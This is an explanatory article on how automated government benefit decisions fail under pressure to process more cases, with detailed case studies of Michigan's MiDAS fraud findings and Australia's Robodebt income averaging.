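# How government AI fails under pressure to process more cases

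## Workload, deadlines and two kinds of error

Every year governments decide an enormous number of individual cases about who gets unemployment pay, food aid, health cover or asylum, and who has to pay money back. For each case, somebody has to collect evidence, apply a rule and tell the person the result. An agency is under throughput pressure when its staff have too many cases, or too little time, to handle them with their usual care. Agencies often respond with automated decision-making, in which software makes all or a substantial part of a decision about a person. Michigan automated fraud findings against unemployment claimants in 2013. Australia automated welfare debts a few years later, and US states now face a January 2027 deadline for checking whether people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, meet new work requirements.

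Some of the worst failures came from software that isn't AI. It applied fixed rules or used data matching, which means comparing records from two sources and treating a discrepancy as a reason to act. People who have just lost a job need money quickly, so speed is not bad in itself. It becomes a problem when agencies achieve it by cutting the time someone would have spent checking whether the decision was right.

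### How a claim moves through an agency

The North Carolina Office of the State Auditor's *First Unemployment Benefit Payment Follow-Up* (2026) describes how the state processes unemployment claims. A worker applies online or by phone, and the application goes into a claims system called SCUBI. The system checks for anything that could affect eligibility, such as a short wage history or a resignation where the law requires a layoff. If SCUBI finds no issue, it pays the claim automatically. If it finds one, staff review the claim by hand and may ask the worker for more information.

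After deciding a case, the agency sends a notice telling the person what it decided and how to contest it. The person can appeal an adverse decision, which may be a denial, a debt, a fraud finding or a cancelled payment. In Michigan, a first appeal took 24 days on average and a second took 36, according to Michigan Business Network's summary of the state agency's annual report. A person who never receives the notice or cannot understand it may not appeal.

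Agencies can use software at any of these steps. It can fetch wage records, produce a risk score that ranks cases by how likely they are to contain error or fraud, apply the rule, or print the letter. An AI agent, which uses tools and records to carry out a task of many steps by itself, could in principle do all of this. The step an agency automates affects who bears the software's mistakes. North Carolina's automatic route can end only in payment, so an error there usually costs the state money and not the claimant. Michigan's 2013 system issued fraud findings automatically, so claimants bore its mistakes.

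The usual safeguard is human review, in which an official with the time, information and authority to change the result examines the case before the decision takes effect. Clicking "approve" on a file the official has no time to read does not count as human review.

### Where the pressure comes from

The most obvious source of pressure is a surge in claims. The US federal standard is for states to make at least 87% of first unemployment payments within 14 days of the first payable week, or 21 days in states without an unpaid waiting week. Nationally, states made 88.3% of first payments on time in the year to March 2020. Then the pandemic put millions of people out of work, and two years later the figure was 58.6%. North Carolina has missed the standard every year since 2011, including years without a surge in claims. Between July 2024 and November 2025 it paid 28% of first claims late, and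 6,041 people waited more than 70 days. Pressure can't explain all of the state's delays. Auditors had previously also blamed a badly designed process and managers who did not track delays.

Pressure also comes from budgets. A federal law of July 2025 will make states pay part of the cost of SNAP, the food aid programme formerly known as food stamps, if too many of their payments contain errors. Arizona's error rate was 8.8% against a threshold of 6%, and ProPublica reported that the state could face penalties of $195.4 million. The state's SNAP agency had just laid off about 500 employees, including some 160 eligibility specialists, so it had to check cases more carefully with fewer people. Arizona's enrolment fell by 55% between April 2025 and April 2026, and the state blamed the drop largely on its own struggles with the new requirements (Mulvihill, Lichtenberg and Schuettler, 2026, *Food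 stamp enrollment plunges*). Nationally, SNAP enrolment fell by more than 13% in a year, and nobody yet knows how many of those people had become ineligible and how many still qualified but missed a deadline or lacked a document.

A backlog results from pressure and adds to it. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, one desk handles cases that arrive at random and take widely varying amounts of time. If incoming cases use up a share ρ of the desk's working time, the average wait before work on a case begins is ρ/(1−ρ) times the average handling time. That wait is four handling times at 80% use, nine at 90%, nineteen at 95% and ninety-nine at 99%. An office with many desks has shorter waits at each level, but they also rise sharply near full use. Above 100%, the queue grows each week by the number of arrivals minus the number of completions.

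A small addition to the work on each case can therefore push an office past its capacity. An agency running at 92% of capacity that spends a tenth longer on each file is now at 101%, and it will never catch up without more staff or fewer cases. Something like this may have happened in Texas. The state's backlog grew by more than 209,000 Medicaid applications and 146,000 SNAP applications between January and August 2026 (Ruhman, *Texas’ Medicaid application backlog grows to more than 210,000, state data shows*, 2026). Advocates and state officials said that new accuracy requirements for SNAP might be the cause. The share of SNAP applications that Texas decided on time fell from 89% in January to 63% in October (Bexar.Report, *Texas SNAP decision timeliness fell to 63% in October*, 2026). The required rate is 95% within 30 days (Huff, *Texas SNAP participation drops to a 17-year low*, 2026).

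### Two ways to be wrong

An agency that decides claims can make two kinds of mistake. A wrongful adverse decision is one that the facts or the law do not support, as when an eligible family loses its food aid. An improper payment is one made to someone not entitled to it or in the wrong amount.

Improper payments get most of the political attention. *Payment Integrity* (2026), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, puts the federal total at about $186 billion for fiscal year 2025, across 64 programmes. Overpayments made up $153 billion of it (GAO, 2026). Such totals include underpayments and, GAO notes, any payment with too little paperwork to show whether it was right, so it is a mistake to read them as fraud, as people often do.

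Suppose an agency wants fewer improper payments and has no extra staff. It can ask every applicant for a second proof of income. Some ineligible applicants will drop out, and so will some eligible ones who can't find the document or whose old employer won't answer the phone. If the agency drops the demand, both groups come back. An agency makes a procedural denial when it refuses or stops a benefit because paperwork is missing, without finding the person ineligible. Such denials are very common. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* presents research that found one in three SNAP applicants fails at the process without being found ineligible.

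A muddled agency can often reduce both kinds of error by fixing its forms. But once an agency makes reasonable use of the evidence it has, it needs better evidence or more time per case to reduce both together, and pressure to process more cases leaves less time for each. The U.S. Department of Labor's targets for unemployment insurance are to make at least 87% of first payments on time and to pay no more than 10% of the money improperly. Michigan's agency reported meeting the first target, with 89% on time, but missing the second, with 21% paid improperly. These figures don't prove that the speed caused the errors.

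What an agency measures also affects which error it will tolerate. The SNAP payment error rate, which will set each state's bill, works like this:

payment error rate = (sum of the differences between what households received and what they were due) ÷ (total benefits paid)

The formula excludes differences of $58 a month or less for eligible households, but includes the whole of any payment to an ineligible household as an error. The national rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026), which runs the programme. If a family that should get $300 a month is wrongly refused, that adds nothing to the numerator or the denominator. As The Hamilton Project points out, rejecting an eligible applicant is not an error by this measure.

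*Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026) shows that enrolling a household lowers a state's error rate whenever the household's expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the existing rate. For a state at 8.8%, a household due $400 a month lowers the rate if its expected error is under about $35. A family with one steady wage probably meets that condition. A family with irregular shifts and relatives who come and go may not, even if it is eligible, so the risk of being dropped falls on people whose lives are hard to document. Corinth also compared states with stronger and weaker incentives to cut their rates and found no link with how far their caseloads fell. This is real evidence against the idea that states respond by simply removing people, but, as he notes, a comparison between states cannot detect an effect that hit all of them at once.

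Government agencies do measure wrongful refusals. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports that 17% of decisions to deny, suspend or end SNAP benefits were inaccurate in fiscal year 2023. The headline rate of 44.5% also counts late notices and unclear letters, so it is not a rate of wrongful denial. The U.S. Department of Labor also has states sample denied unemployment claims. In SNAP, however, what a state owes depends only on its payment error rate.

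### What a fraud flag is worth

Agencies under pressure often turn to software that picks out suspicious claims, and the results are easy to misread. Suppose an agency receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. The detector would flag 18,000 fraudulent claims and 49,000 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
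|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Honest | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| All claims | 67,000 | 933,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 67,000 flags, 18,000 are right, or about 27%, so nearly three out of four people flagged have done nothing wrong. The base rate of fraud is low, with 49 honest claimants for every fraudulent one, so even a small error rate among honest claimants produces many false flags. If 20% of claims were fraudulent, the same detector would be right about 82% of the time. An agency can therefore learn very little from a vendor's accuracy figures until it knows how common fraud is among its own claimants.

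None of this is a disaster if a flag merely starts an inquiry. Suppose the agency has twenty reviewers who each work 1,600 hours a year. Together they have 1,920,000 minutes, or about 29 minutes per flag, which is enough to read a file and perhaps ring an employer. If the agency then runs the detector over ten times as many claims, for instance by going back through old years, there are 670,000 flags and under three minutes for each. The agency can still say truthfully that an official looks at every case. But three minutes is hardly enough to do more than read the flag, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

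Making the detector stricter has a similar effect. Suppose a new setting catches 95% of the fraud and flags 10% of honest claims. The agency catches 1,000 more fraudulent claims but also flags 49,000 more honest ones, and reviewers' time per flag drops to about 16 minutes.

### From judging cases to designing systems

Automation also changes who makes the decision. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Bovens and Zouridis traced this change in the Dutch student grants office. At first, officials knew many of the students and used their own judgement, which was sometimes awful. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s, officials' discretion was largely limited to accepting or rejecting what the computer proposed, and in practice they accepted it. After 1986, staff typed in the forms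 and the computer decided. A person assessed the application only if the student lodged a formal objection.

Speeding fines also became automated after 1990. A camera recorded the number plate, a central agency's computer sent the fine, and nobody considered the circumstances unless the driver appealed. Bovens and Zouridis call an office street-level if officials decide cases themselves, screen-level if they work through a computer that does most of the deciding, and system-level if staff no longer handle individual cases but build and link systems.

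"From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies" also saw benefits in automation. A computer can't look out of the window and be swayed by seeing that a student came by car, and the paper cites research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly with full support from expert systems. But discretion had moved to the people who turn a statute into code, because they must choose what a vague term means and which records to connect. An administrative court later rejected the way the Dutch designers had translated the rules on travel expenses. A designer who misreads such a rule gets every case wrong in the same way, whereas a caseworker's misreading affects only her own files. Australia's Robodebt scheme repeated this kind of error across hundreds of thousands of people. If officials look at a case only after someone objects, people who don't object never get a human review.

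### How checks wear thin

Few officials set out to abolish a safeguard, but *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how safeguards weaken anyway. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial accidents, pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unbearable workload and unsafe performance. Managers push away from economic failure by demanding efficiency, and staff move away from unbearable workload by finding easier ways to do the job. Both movements carry the organisation towards unsafe performance.

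Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People responsible for cargo, passengers, timetables and docking had each made savings that looked sensible, and none of them could see the whole. Having several layers of protection makes this drift harder to notice, because skipping one has no visible effect. People therefore go on skipping it, and the layers decay together. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* later reproduced the drift in a computer simulation, which shows that the account is internally consistent but not that any given office behaves that way.

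Applying Rasmussen's model to a benefits agency is an analogy, though a fairly close one. The designer assumes that a reviewer will catch the bad flags. The reviewer, who has three minutes per case, assumes that the detector is mostly right and that an appeal will correct any remaining errors. When she stops phoning employers, she sees no immediate consequence. The agency's errors are also harder to see than the accidents in the analogy. Everyone notices when a ferry capsizes, but a family that wrongly loses its food aid may just stop applying. Rasmussen doubted that campaigns for a better safety culture could have a lasting effect, because they work only while somebody keeps pushing them. He preferred to show people when they were working near the limit of safe operation. For a benefits agency, that would mean counting wrongful refusals as carefully as improper payments and showing the count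 to the managers who set the targets.

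## Michigan: automated fraud findings against unemployment claimants, 2013 to 2015

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to automatically find people responsible for fraud, fine them and start collecting the money. MiDAS ran on fixed chains of if-then rules, not AI. Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described these rules as "logic trees" in his *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* and called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

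### Why Michigan bought it

The Great Recession pushed unemployment in Michigan above 14%, and the state borrowed almost $4 billion from the federal government to keep paying benefits. In March 2011 the state's Auditor General estimated that the unemployment agency had lost $260 million through overpayments and fraud it failed to catch during the surge in claims (Pluta, 2011, *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office*). The agency disputed some of the fraud cases.

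Legislators responded with a law that cut benefits from 26 weeks to 20, which was expected to save about $240 million a year (MichiganVotes, *2011 HB 4408*, 2011). The law also required the agency to buy fraud-detection software. Its sponsor, Jim Stamas, told Headapohl (*State House approves bill to root out unemployment fraud*, 2011) that fraud cost the state over $100 million a year, and that the software would cost $5 million, which would be covered by fines and penalties on people accused of fraud.

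The agency was also replacing its whole claims system, a 30-year-old mainframe, under a contract worth about $47 million. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) says the project aimed to pay only people who qualified, handle claims faster, and cut costs by shedding more than 400 workers, about a third of the staff. After cuts that large, the agency couldn't expect the remaining staff to read every file. The state's tender, quoted in Lawson's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, required a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". If someone didn't answer a questionnaire, the system had to be able to decide on whatever information it already held.

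CSG Government Solutions, the consultancy that helped write the tender, thought the agency's staff were too reluctant to find fraud and advised the agency to change that culture. But CSG also suggested that an examiner check each decision the computer recommended. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval only if they disagreed with the computer. The agency instead had the computer make the decisions without an examiner's review.

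By the time MiDAS went live, the worst of the recession was over. The pressure to process more cases came largely from the agency's choice to have fewer staff, and MiDAS added to the work by searching claims going back to 2007. *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency modernizes claims and tax processing*, a sales case study for MiDAS's maker, Fast Enterprises, credits the system with a 105% rise in eligibility decisions despite a smaller workforce.

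### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

MiDAS compared claimants' reports with records from employers and other agencies. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic correspondence and 14 if they received paper mail. If they didn't answer in time, their silence counted under the rules as proof that they had knowingly lied. The new form, unlike the agency's old one, did not warn them about this.

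Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS, the automated system, could not tell a lie from a mistake. The form asked claimants whether they had intentionally given false information, and then why they had thought they were entitled to benefits. Someone who answered "no" to the first question still got a fraud finding if they ticked any of three particular boxes under the second. *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases* (Gerdes, 2016) quotes the Auditor General's example of a claimant who said they needed the money.

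After a fraud finding, the claimant had 30 days to appeal. Then came a demand for the overpaid benefits, a penalty of up to four times that amount, and interest. For most sums this meant:

total demand = overpayment + (4 × overpayment) = 5 × overpayment, plus interest

Patti Jo Cahoo, who later sued, faced a total of $35,475 for an alleged overpayment of $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380. If a claimant didn't pay, MiDAS arranged to intercept their state and federal tax refunds. If that wasn't enough, the agency garnished their wages.

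Many of the discrepancies came from the way the agency handled earnings. Claimants reported their wages by the week, but employers usually reported them by the quarter. Where it had no weekly figures from the employer, the agency spread the money evenly:

assumed weekly wage = wages for the quarter ÷ 13

Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes how this affected Kevin Grifka, who earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before losing his job at the start of February. The agency claimed that he had earned $723.62, one-thirteenth of that total, in every week of the quarter, including the weeks when he was out of work. By this method, anyone who lost a job partway through a quarter and promptly claimed benefits could appear to have lied. In another case, the agency decided that Khadija Cole had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks, a uniformity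 that an official looking at the figures might have questioned.

### Theresa Martin's $9,000 bill

*Unemployed and Under Attack* (Northern Express, 2016) describes Theresa Martin, who worked part-time in 2013 while collecting benefits. Her employer paid her every two weeks, and the agency wanted weekly figures. She divided each payment by two, but her employer reported what she had actually earned each week.

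Suppose a claimant earned $100 one week and $300 the next (these figures are invented), but reported the average, $200, for each week. Her report and the record of her earnings both total $400, but the weekly amounts differ, so a computer that compares them week by week finds two false statements. A clerk who saw both records could have resolved the discrepancy with one phone call.

Martin had received $2,000 in benefits, and the state billed her almost $9,000. Since the bill was about five times the alleged overpayment, the agency must have treated roughly $1,800 of her benefits as fraud. She was frightened and paid some of the penalty, and the state took her income tax refund. She didn't learn the details of the accusation until a year and a half after the bill arrived, when a judge dismissed the case almost immediately. She then called the agency every day to get back the $5,200 it had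 collected.

### How many findings were wrong

The Auditor General counted 60,324 fraud findings, on 47,350 claims, between October 2013 and March 2015. In 2016 the agency reviewed 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone. It reversed 93% of them, according to Michigan Public's *State review* that December. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies this commonly quoted rate too broadly, to all 60,000 or so findings, when the review covered only some of them.

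The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) provides a better figure. This fuller review covered every unappealed fraud penalty from the period and separated the findings by who had made them.

| | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
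| All | 62,784 | 70% |

Reversals totaled 43,928, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. Carr says in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the state wrongly accused about 40,000 people. That figure is plausible but on the high side. The cases involved 49,910 people, some with more than one case. The agency upheld 18,856 findings, so at most that many people had no reversals, which leaves at least 31,000 who had one or more. The maximum is 43,928, if every reversal belonged to a different person.

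A reversal didn't always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't owed but hadn't intended to cheat. The 85% is therefore the rate at which fraud findings were reversed, and the share of people whose benefits had been correct was lower. But the penalty depended on the fraud finding, so someone who had made an honest $1,800 mistake should have owed $1,800, not $9,000.

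### Did human involvement help?

The error rate in the table is half as high for cases with human involvement. That involvement may have helped, but these figures can't prove it, because cases weren't assigned to investigators at random and the ones they received may have been different to begin with. For instance, claimants who had sent in an explanation may have been more likely to reach a person.

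It is also unclear how much the staff did. In Hyon Pak's case, an employee typed his old handwritten answers into MiDAS and opened the fraud cases, and the computer closed them about four hours later. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided Kristen Mendyk's case, but the log listed the decisions under "batch", the label for automatic processing, and showed them going through within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

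When staff decided cases, they used the same logic trees as the computer. If a claimant hadn't answered the questionnaire, the rules required staff to find fraud too. They had no authority to change the result, so this was not human review in any useful sense.

The 2017 figures show that a person's involvement was not enough to make the findings reliable, since 44% of those findings still failed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for an earlier batch of 6,872 reversals in cases with staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter. The U.S. Department of Labor had since disallowed this, and the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do. Some of these claimants may have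 worked while claiming benefits, but the agency couldn't show it.

### Missing records

Other errors came from data missing from MiDAS. Some of the agency's records were lost or corrupted when it moved them out of the old mainframe, according to a Detroit Free Press investigation republished by Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, truthfully told the agency in 2013 that he had quit his job, and it denied him benefits for that reason. It then accused him of fraud anyway. At his hearing in April 2014, the agency's representative conceded that he had not committed fraud.

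MiDAS also couldn't read documents that claimants faxed or mailed, which the agency scanned into a separate system. Nathan Gazza of Marquette faxed the agency a form, but nobody processed it before the fraud finding against him. CSG warned in May 2014 that the original documents behind converted cases were often no longer available. In September it warned that the scanning software was not fully integrated with MiDAS, but the automatic findings continued for almost another year.

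### Why notices and appeals didn't stop it

Most people never appealed. Appeals had resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period, about 7% of the total, and 62,784 went unappealed.

One reason is that many people didn't know about the accusation. The agency posted notices to the online accounts that claimants used to manage their benefits, often long after the benefits had stopped. Mark Risk, Martin's lawyer, recalled a caseworker telling him that the agency sent the later collection notice by post because people weren't looking at their accounts. Paper letters went to old addresses, and the agency often did nothing when they came back. Some claimants were also careless. Cahoo admitted deleting emails from the agency, though she said they didn't look important.

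Claimants who did find out about the fraud findings had trouble defending themselves. The notices said that they had misled the agency but not which of their statements were false. The notices also didn't mention that people with a good reason could appeal late. It was hard to reach the agency by phone, too. The Auditor General found that about 90% of more than 260,000 calls in one month of 2014 went unanswered.

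Still, the appeals that did take place should have alarmed the agency. According to an audit reported in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings they reviewed, compared with 21% of the agency's other decisions. But overturning a finding corrected one person's case and left the rule in place for everyone else. By April 2015, more than 26,000 appeals of all kinds were waiting for a judge.

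Suspected fraud rose about fivefold after MiDAS began, and the state's fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Legislators took $10 million from the fund to help balance the budget. On paper, a false finding that nobody appealed looked the same as a correct one, and it brought in revenue. This doesn't prove that officials kept the system going for the money.

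### How it came out

Only people who saw many cases together could work out what was happening. Lawyers at the Sugar Law Center in Detroit and a clinic at the University of Michigan Law School compared their clients' stories and worked out the rules from them. In May 2015 Luke Shaefer and Steve Gray, who directed the clinic, sent the U.S. Department of Labor a memo about the problem. The Auditor General published criticisms the following month, and local reporters covered the story for years.

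Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director who worked on the agency's policies, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that his superiors hadn't listened.

The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. Its director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, testified that she gave the order because staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. But the vendor, quoted by Kohl, said the agency asked for the change only once the newspapers had made it a big enough issue. In September a federal official told Moffet-Massey that an automated system may not make a fraud determination. She replied that her staff had searched the federal manuals and found no such limit. The U.S. Department of Labor formally found a violation in November. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, then pressed the state to re-examine the old cases.

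### The lawsuits and the settlement

A first federal suit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, ended in early 2017, when the agency agreed to review its fraud findings from the automated period and suspend collections on them. The state refunded $20.8 million that year and dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WXYZ's *Michigan reverses 70 percent of fraud cases, to refund $21M*. New legislation barred fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer, and the state cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100%.

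In *Cahoo*, five claimants sued the companies and officials behind MiDAS for violating their right to due process, which includes fair notice of an accusation and a chance to answer it. Fast Enterprises replied that it had followed the agency's directions in good faith. According to Kohl, the company maintained that the system worked as the state intended.

Fast was largely right that the agency set the rules. An agency manager testified that the agency alone controlled the logic trees, and the tender had asked for automatic decisions when people didn't respond. Most of the harm came from the system doing what the agency had ordered, though that defence doesn't cover the lost records. The defence also didn't satisfy Lawson. Fast had configured almost all of MiDAS and promised that its letters would comply with the law, and Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives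 to examine claims and establish the facts. Lawson wrote that software was clearly not such a representative. In March 2021 he allowed the case to continue against Fast, CSG, Moffet-Massey and Geskey, without deciding whether they were liable. He had already declined, in his *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, to let the five plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone else.

Claimants got compensation through *Bauserman*, a class action against the agency in the state courts. An appeals court dismissed the case in July 2017 because the claimants had missed a filing deadline, but the Michigan Supreme Court revived it and ruled in 2022 that they could seek damages. The state settled for $20 million. Claimants had until early April 2023 to meet the settlement deadlines (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Wrongful unemployment class action settlement deadlines approach in early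 April*, 2023), and the Court of Claims approved the payout in late January 2024, more than eight years after the suit began. The money went to about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees.

Some collections continued. In March 2020 the University of Michigan clinic told state senators that the agency was still pursuing close to 20,000 people over fraud findings from MiDAS. That is close to the 18,856 findings the agency's own review had upheld, so many of the cases were probably the same. Kohl wrote in 2024 that the agency was still taking wages from some people who had missed the 30-day deadline, because it regarded the findings against them as final.

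## Australia: Robodebt and the payment cancellations that followed

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients. The scheme, which the press called Robodebt, used data matching and simple arithmetic, not AI. Software compared the income people had reported to Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over a period of up to a year. It then treated this average as the person's actual income and billed them for any benefits that income would have ruled out.

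Michigan had averaged quarterly wages in much the same way. Australia averaged over longer periods and billed far more people, and it was still doing so almost five years after government lawyers first doubted it was legal. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its head, former Queensland chief justice Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" in the overview that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints.

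### How averaging turned true reports into debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so that people get help in the weeks when they have no work. Employers' reports to the tax office gave a total for the year. To get from one to the other, the system used this rule:

assumed income per fortnight = earnings the employer reported ÷ fortnights in the period the employer gave

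Employers could give the financial year in which someone had worked instead of the exact dates. The financial year runs from July to June and contains 26 fortnights.

For example, a woman might earn A$26,000 between July and December, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and then lose her job. She claims benefits for the 13 fortnights from January to June and truthfully reports no income each time. The system divides A$26,000 by the 26 fortnights in the year and assigns her A$1,000 in each, which makes all 13 of her reports look false.

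To see what debt follows, suppose that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. (These rules are invented, and simpler than the real ones.) Someone with an income of A$1,000 would lose A$450 of the benefit, so the system concludes that the government overpaid her by A$450 thirteen times:

alleged debt = 13 × A$450 = A$5,850

with a 10% penalty = A$6,435

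She owes nothing. She was billed A$6,435 because her employer had left the dates she worked off a form. With those dates, the same software would have spread the A$26,000 over the 13 fortnights before she claimed and found no debt.

Exact dates didn't help people whose pay went up and down. Under the same invented rules, someone who is on benefits all year and earns A$2,000 one fortnight and nothing the next should get no benefit in the first and A$600 in the second, or A$7,800 over the year. Averaging treats her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, which reduces her benefit to A$150 each time, or A$3,900 over the year. She would appear to owe the other A$3,900. Averaging could also miss real overpayments. Someone who hides A$200 of earnings every second fortnight averages A$100, which is within the limit, and appears to owe nothing.

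Peter Whiteford of the Australian National University warned about income averaging in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he recalled thinking at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

### Who had to do the checking

The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had been comparing its records with the tax office's since 1991. Its staff had time to investigate only about 20,000 discrepancies a year, so they concentrated on the files most likely to contain a large overpayment. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* describes these investigations. The paper is by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues at the office of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. An officer first asked the person for payslips. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer usually used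 legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. The department's guidelines allowed averaging only after the officer had tried "every possible means" of finding the real figures, and they warned that an averaged debt could be too high or too low.

Robodebt removed nearly all of this work from the department's side.

| Step | Before Robodebt | Under the 2016 online system |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the file | An officer checked whether anything in it explained the discrepancy | No officer looked before the letter went out |
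| Finding fortnightly pay | An officer asked the person, then usually the employer | The person had to find the figures and type them in |
| Averaging | An officer could use it as a last resort | Software applied it if the person gave no acceptable figures |
| 10% penalty | An officer had to be satisfied that the person had no reasonable excuse | Software added it unless the person ticked a box about "personal factors" |

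Meers and colleagues call the decision to accept averaged data "fundamental to the efficiency and scale of the system". Without that decision, officers would have had to seek payroll records for many individual cases.

A government is supposed to show that a debt exists before it collects one. Under Robodebt, the discrepancy counted as proof of a debt, and recipients had to rebut it with evidence of their earnings from as much as five years earlier. The department's website had said people needed to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business or wouldn't help, and some recipients were embarrassed to tell an old boss they had been on benefits.

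People could also end up with a debt by answering honestly. The department first sent a letter asking them to go online and confirm their employer's name and their earnings for the period. Many did because the total was correct, but nobody had warned them that the system would then average it.

Staff who had taken advice on "behavioural insights" left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people towards the website. As in Michigan, many notices went to old addresses or to online accounts that people had stopped checking. The notices didn't explain how the debt had been calculated. Recipients had 28 days to agree on a repayment plan before the department began taking money out of their benefits, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. People no longer on benefits could face debt collectors and lose their tax refunds, and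 the government could stop people with unpaid debts from leaving the country.

### The savings target and the legal advice

The pressure to process more cases came from the budget, not from a queue of people waiting for these decisions. The coalition government that took office in September 2013 had promised to control spending, and in January 2015 its new social services minister, Scott Morrison, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

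Officials at Human Services already had a proposal, which they had described in late 2014 to the Department of Social Services, the department responsible for benefits law and policy. Social Services' lawyers pointed out that the law required using a person's actual fortnightly income, so averaging might be inconsistent with it. Its policy staff added that a debt calculated by averaging might be wrong.

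The warning reached the minister, Morrison, in a briefing dated 12 February 2015, which noted Social Services' advice that the plan would need new legislation. He signed the briefing on 20 February, authorising the two departments to develop the plan and consider the legal change. By 3 March, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal stating that no legislation was necessary. The draft did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the proposal on 25 March, along with 50 other social services measures.

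Asking Parliament for the legislation would have been awkward because the law would have had to change retrospectively the basis on which people had received benefits for years. Holmes thought the public and Parliament would certainly have resisted it.

The government expected the whole package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt. Officials planned 866,857 reviews covering three past financial years and expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 per review, including those that would find nothing. At 20,000 reviews a year, the existing staff would have needed 43 years to finish, so the savings depended on a process that ran largely without staff.

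The estimate also had a flaw unrelated to averaging. Officials assumed that the uninvestigated discrepancies contained a great deal of money, but staff had already picked out the 20,000 or so most promising files in each of those years, and these had probably yielded most of the money there was to find.

### 20,000 letters a week

The department tried the method in 2015 with staff doing the work by hand. Only about 40% of the people it wrote to made contact. The Royal Commission inferred from this that, at full scale, 60% of the planned reviews would end in averaged debts that were probably inaccurate. The department never properly evaluated the trial.

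The Department of Human Services introduced the online system to about 1,000 recipients in July 2016. In September it began sending 20,000 letters a week, so it started as many cases each week as its staff had once investigated in a year. It expected to make 783,000 assessments in the 2016–17 financial year, about 39 times the earlier annual number.

The system was not ready. The department had not yet tested the screens on recipients and had scheduled that testing for 2017. The software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. When it failed to match an employer's name in two sets of records, it could count the same earnings twice. The site went down from time to time, and the department's compliance officers struggled to use it. Of everyone the online system had processed by 27 January 2017, 76% (99,404 people) had debts based on averaging.

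Managers judged the scheme by how many reviews it completed and how much money it saved. It was doing very well on both measures, and throughout 2016 they told the minister so without mentioning the system's faults or their staff's concerns. In January 2017 a Centrelink worker told a journalist that colleagues had warned of incorrect debts. According to a summary of her complaints, officers were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence that the person or the employer had already supplied. Alan Tudge, the human services minister, dictated a response in under 15 minutes and did not address the incorrect debts. The department publicly dismissed her claims but also introduced a manual check.

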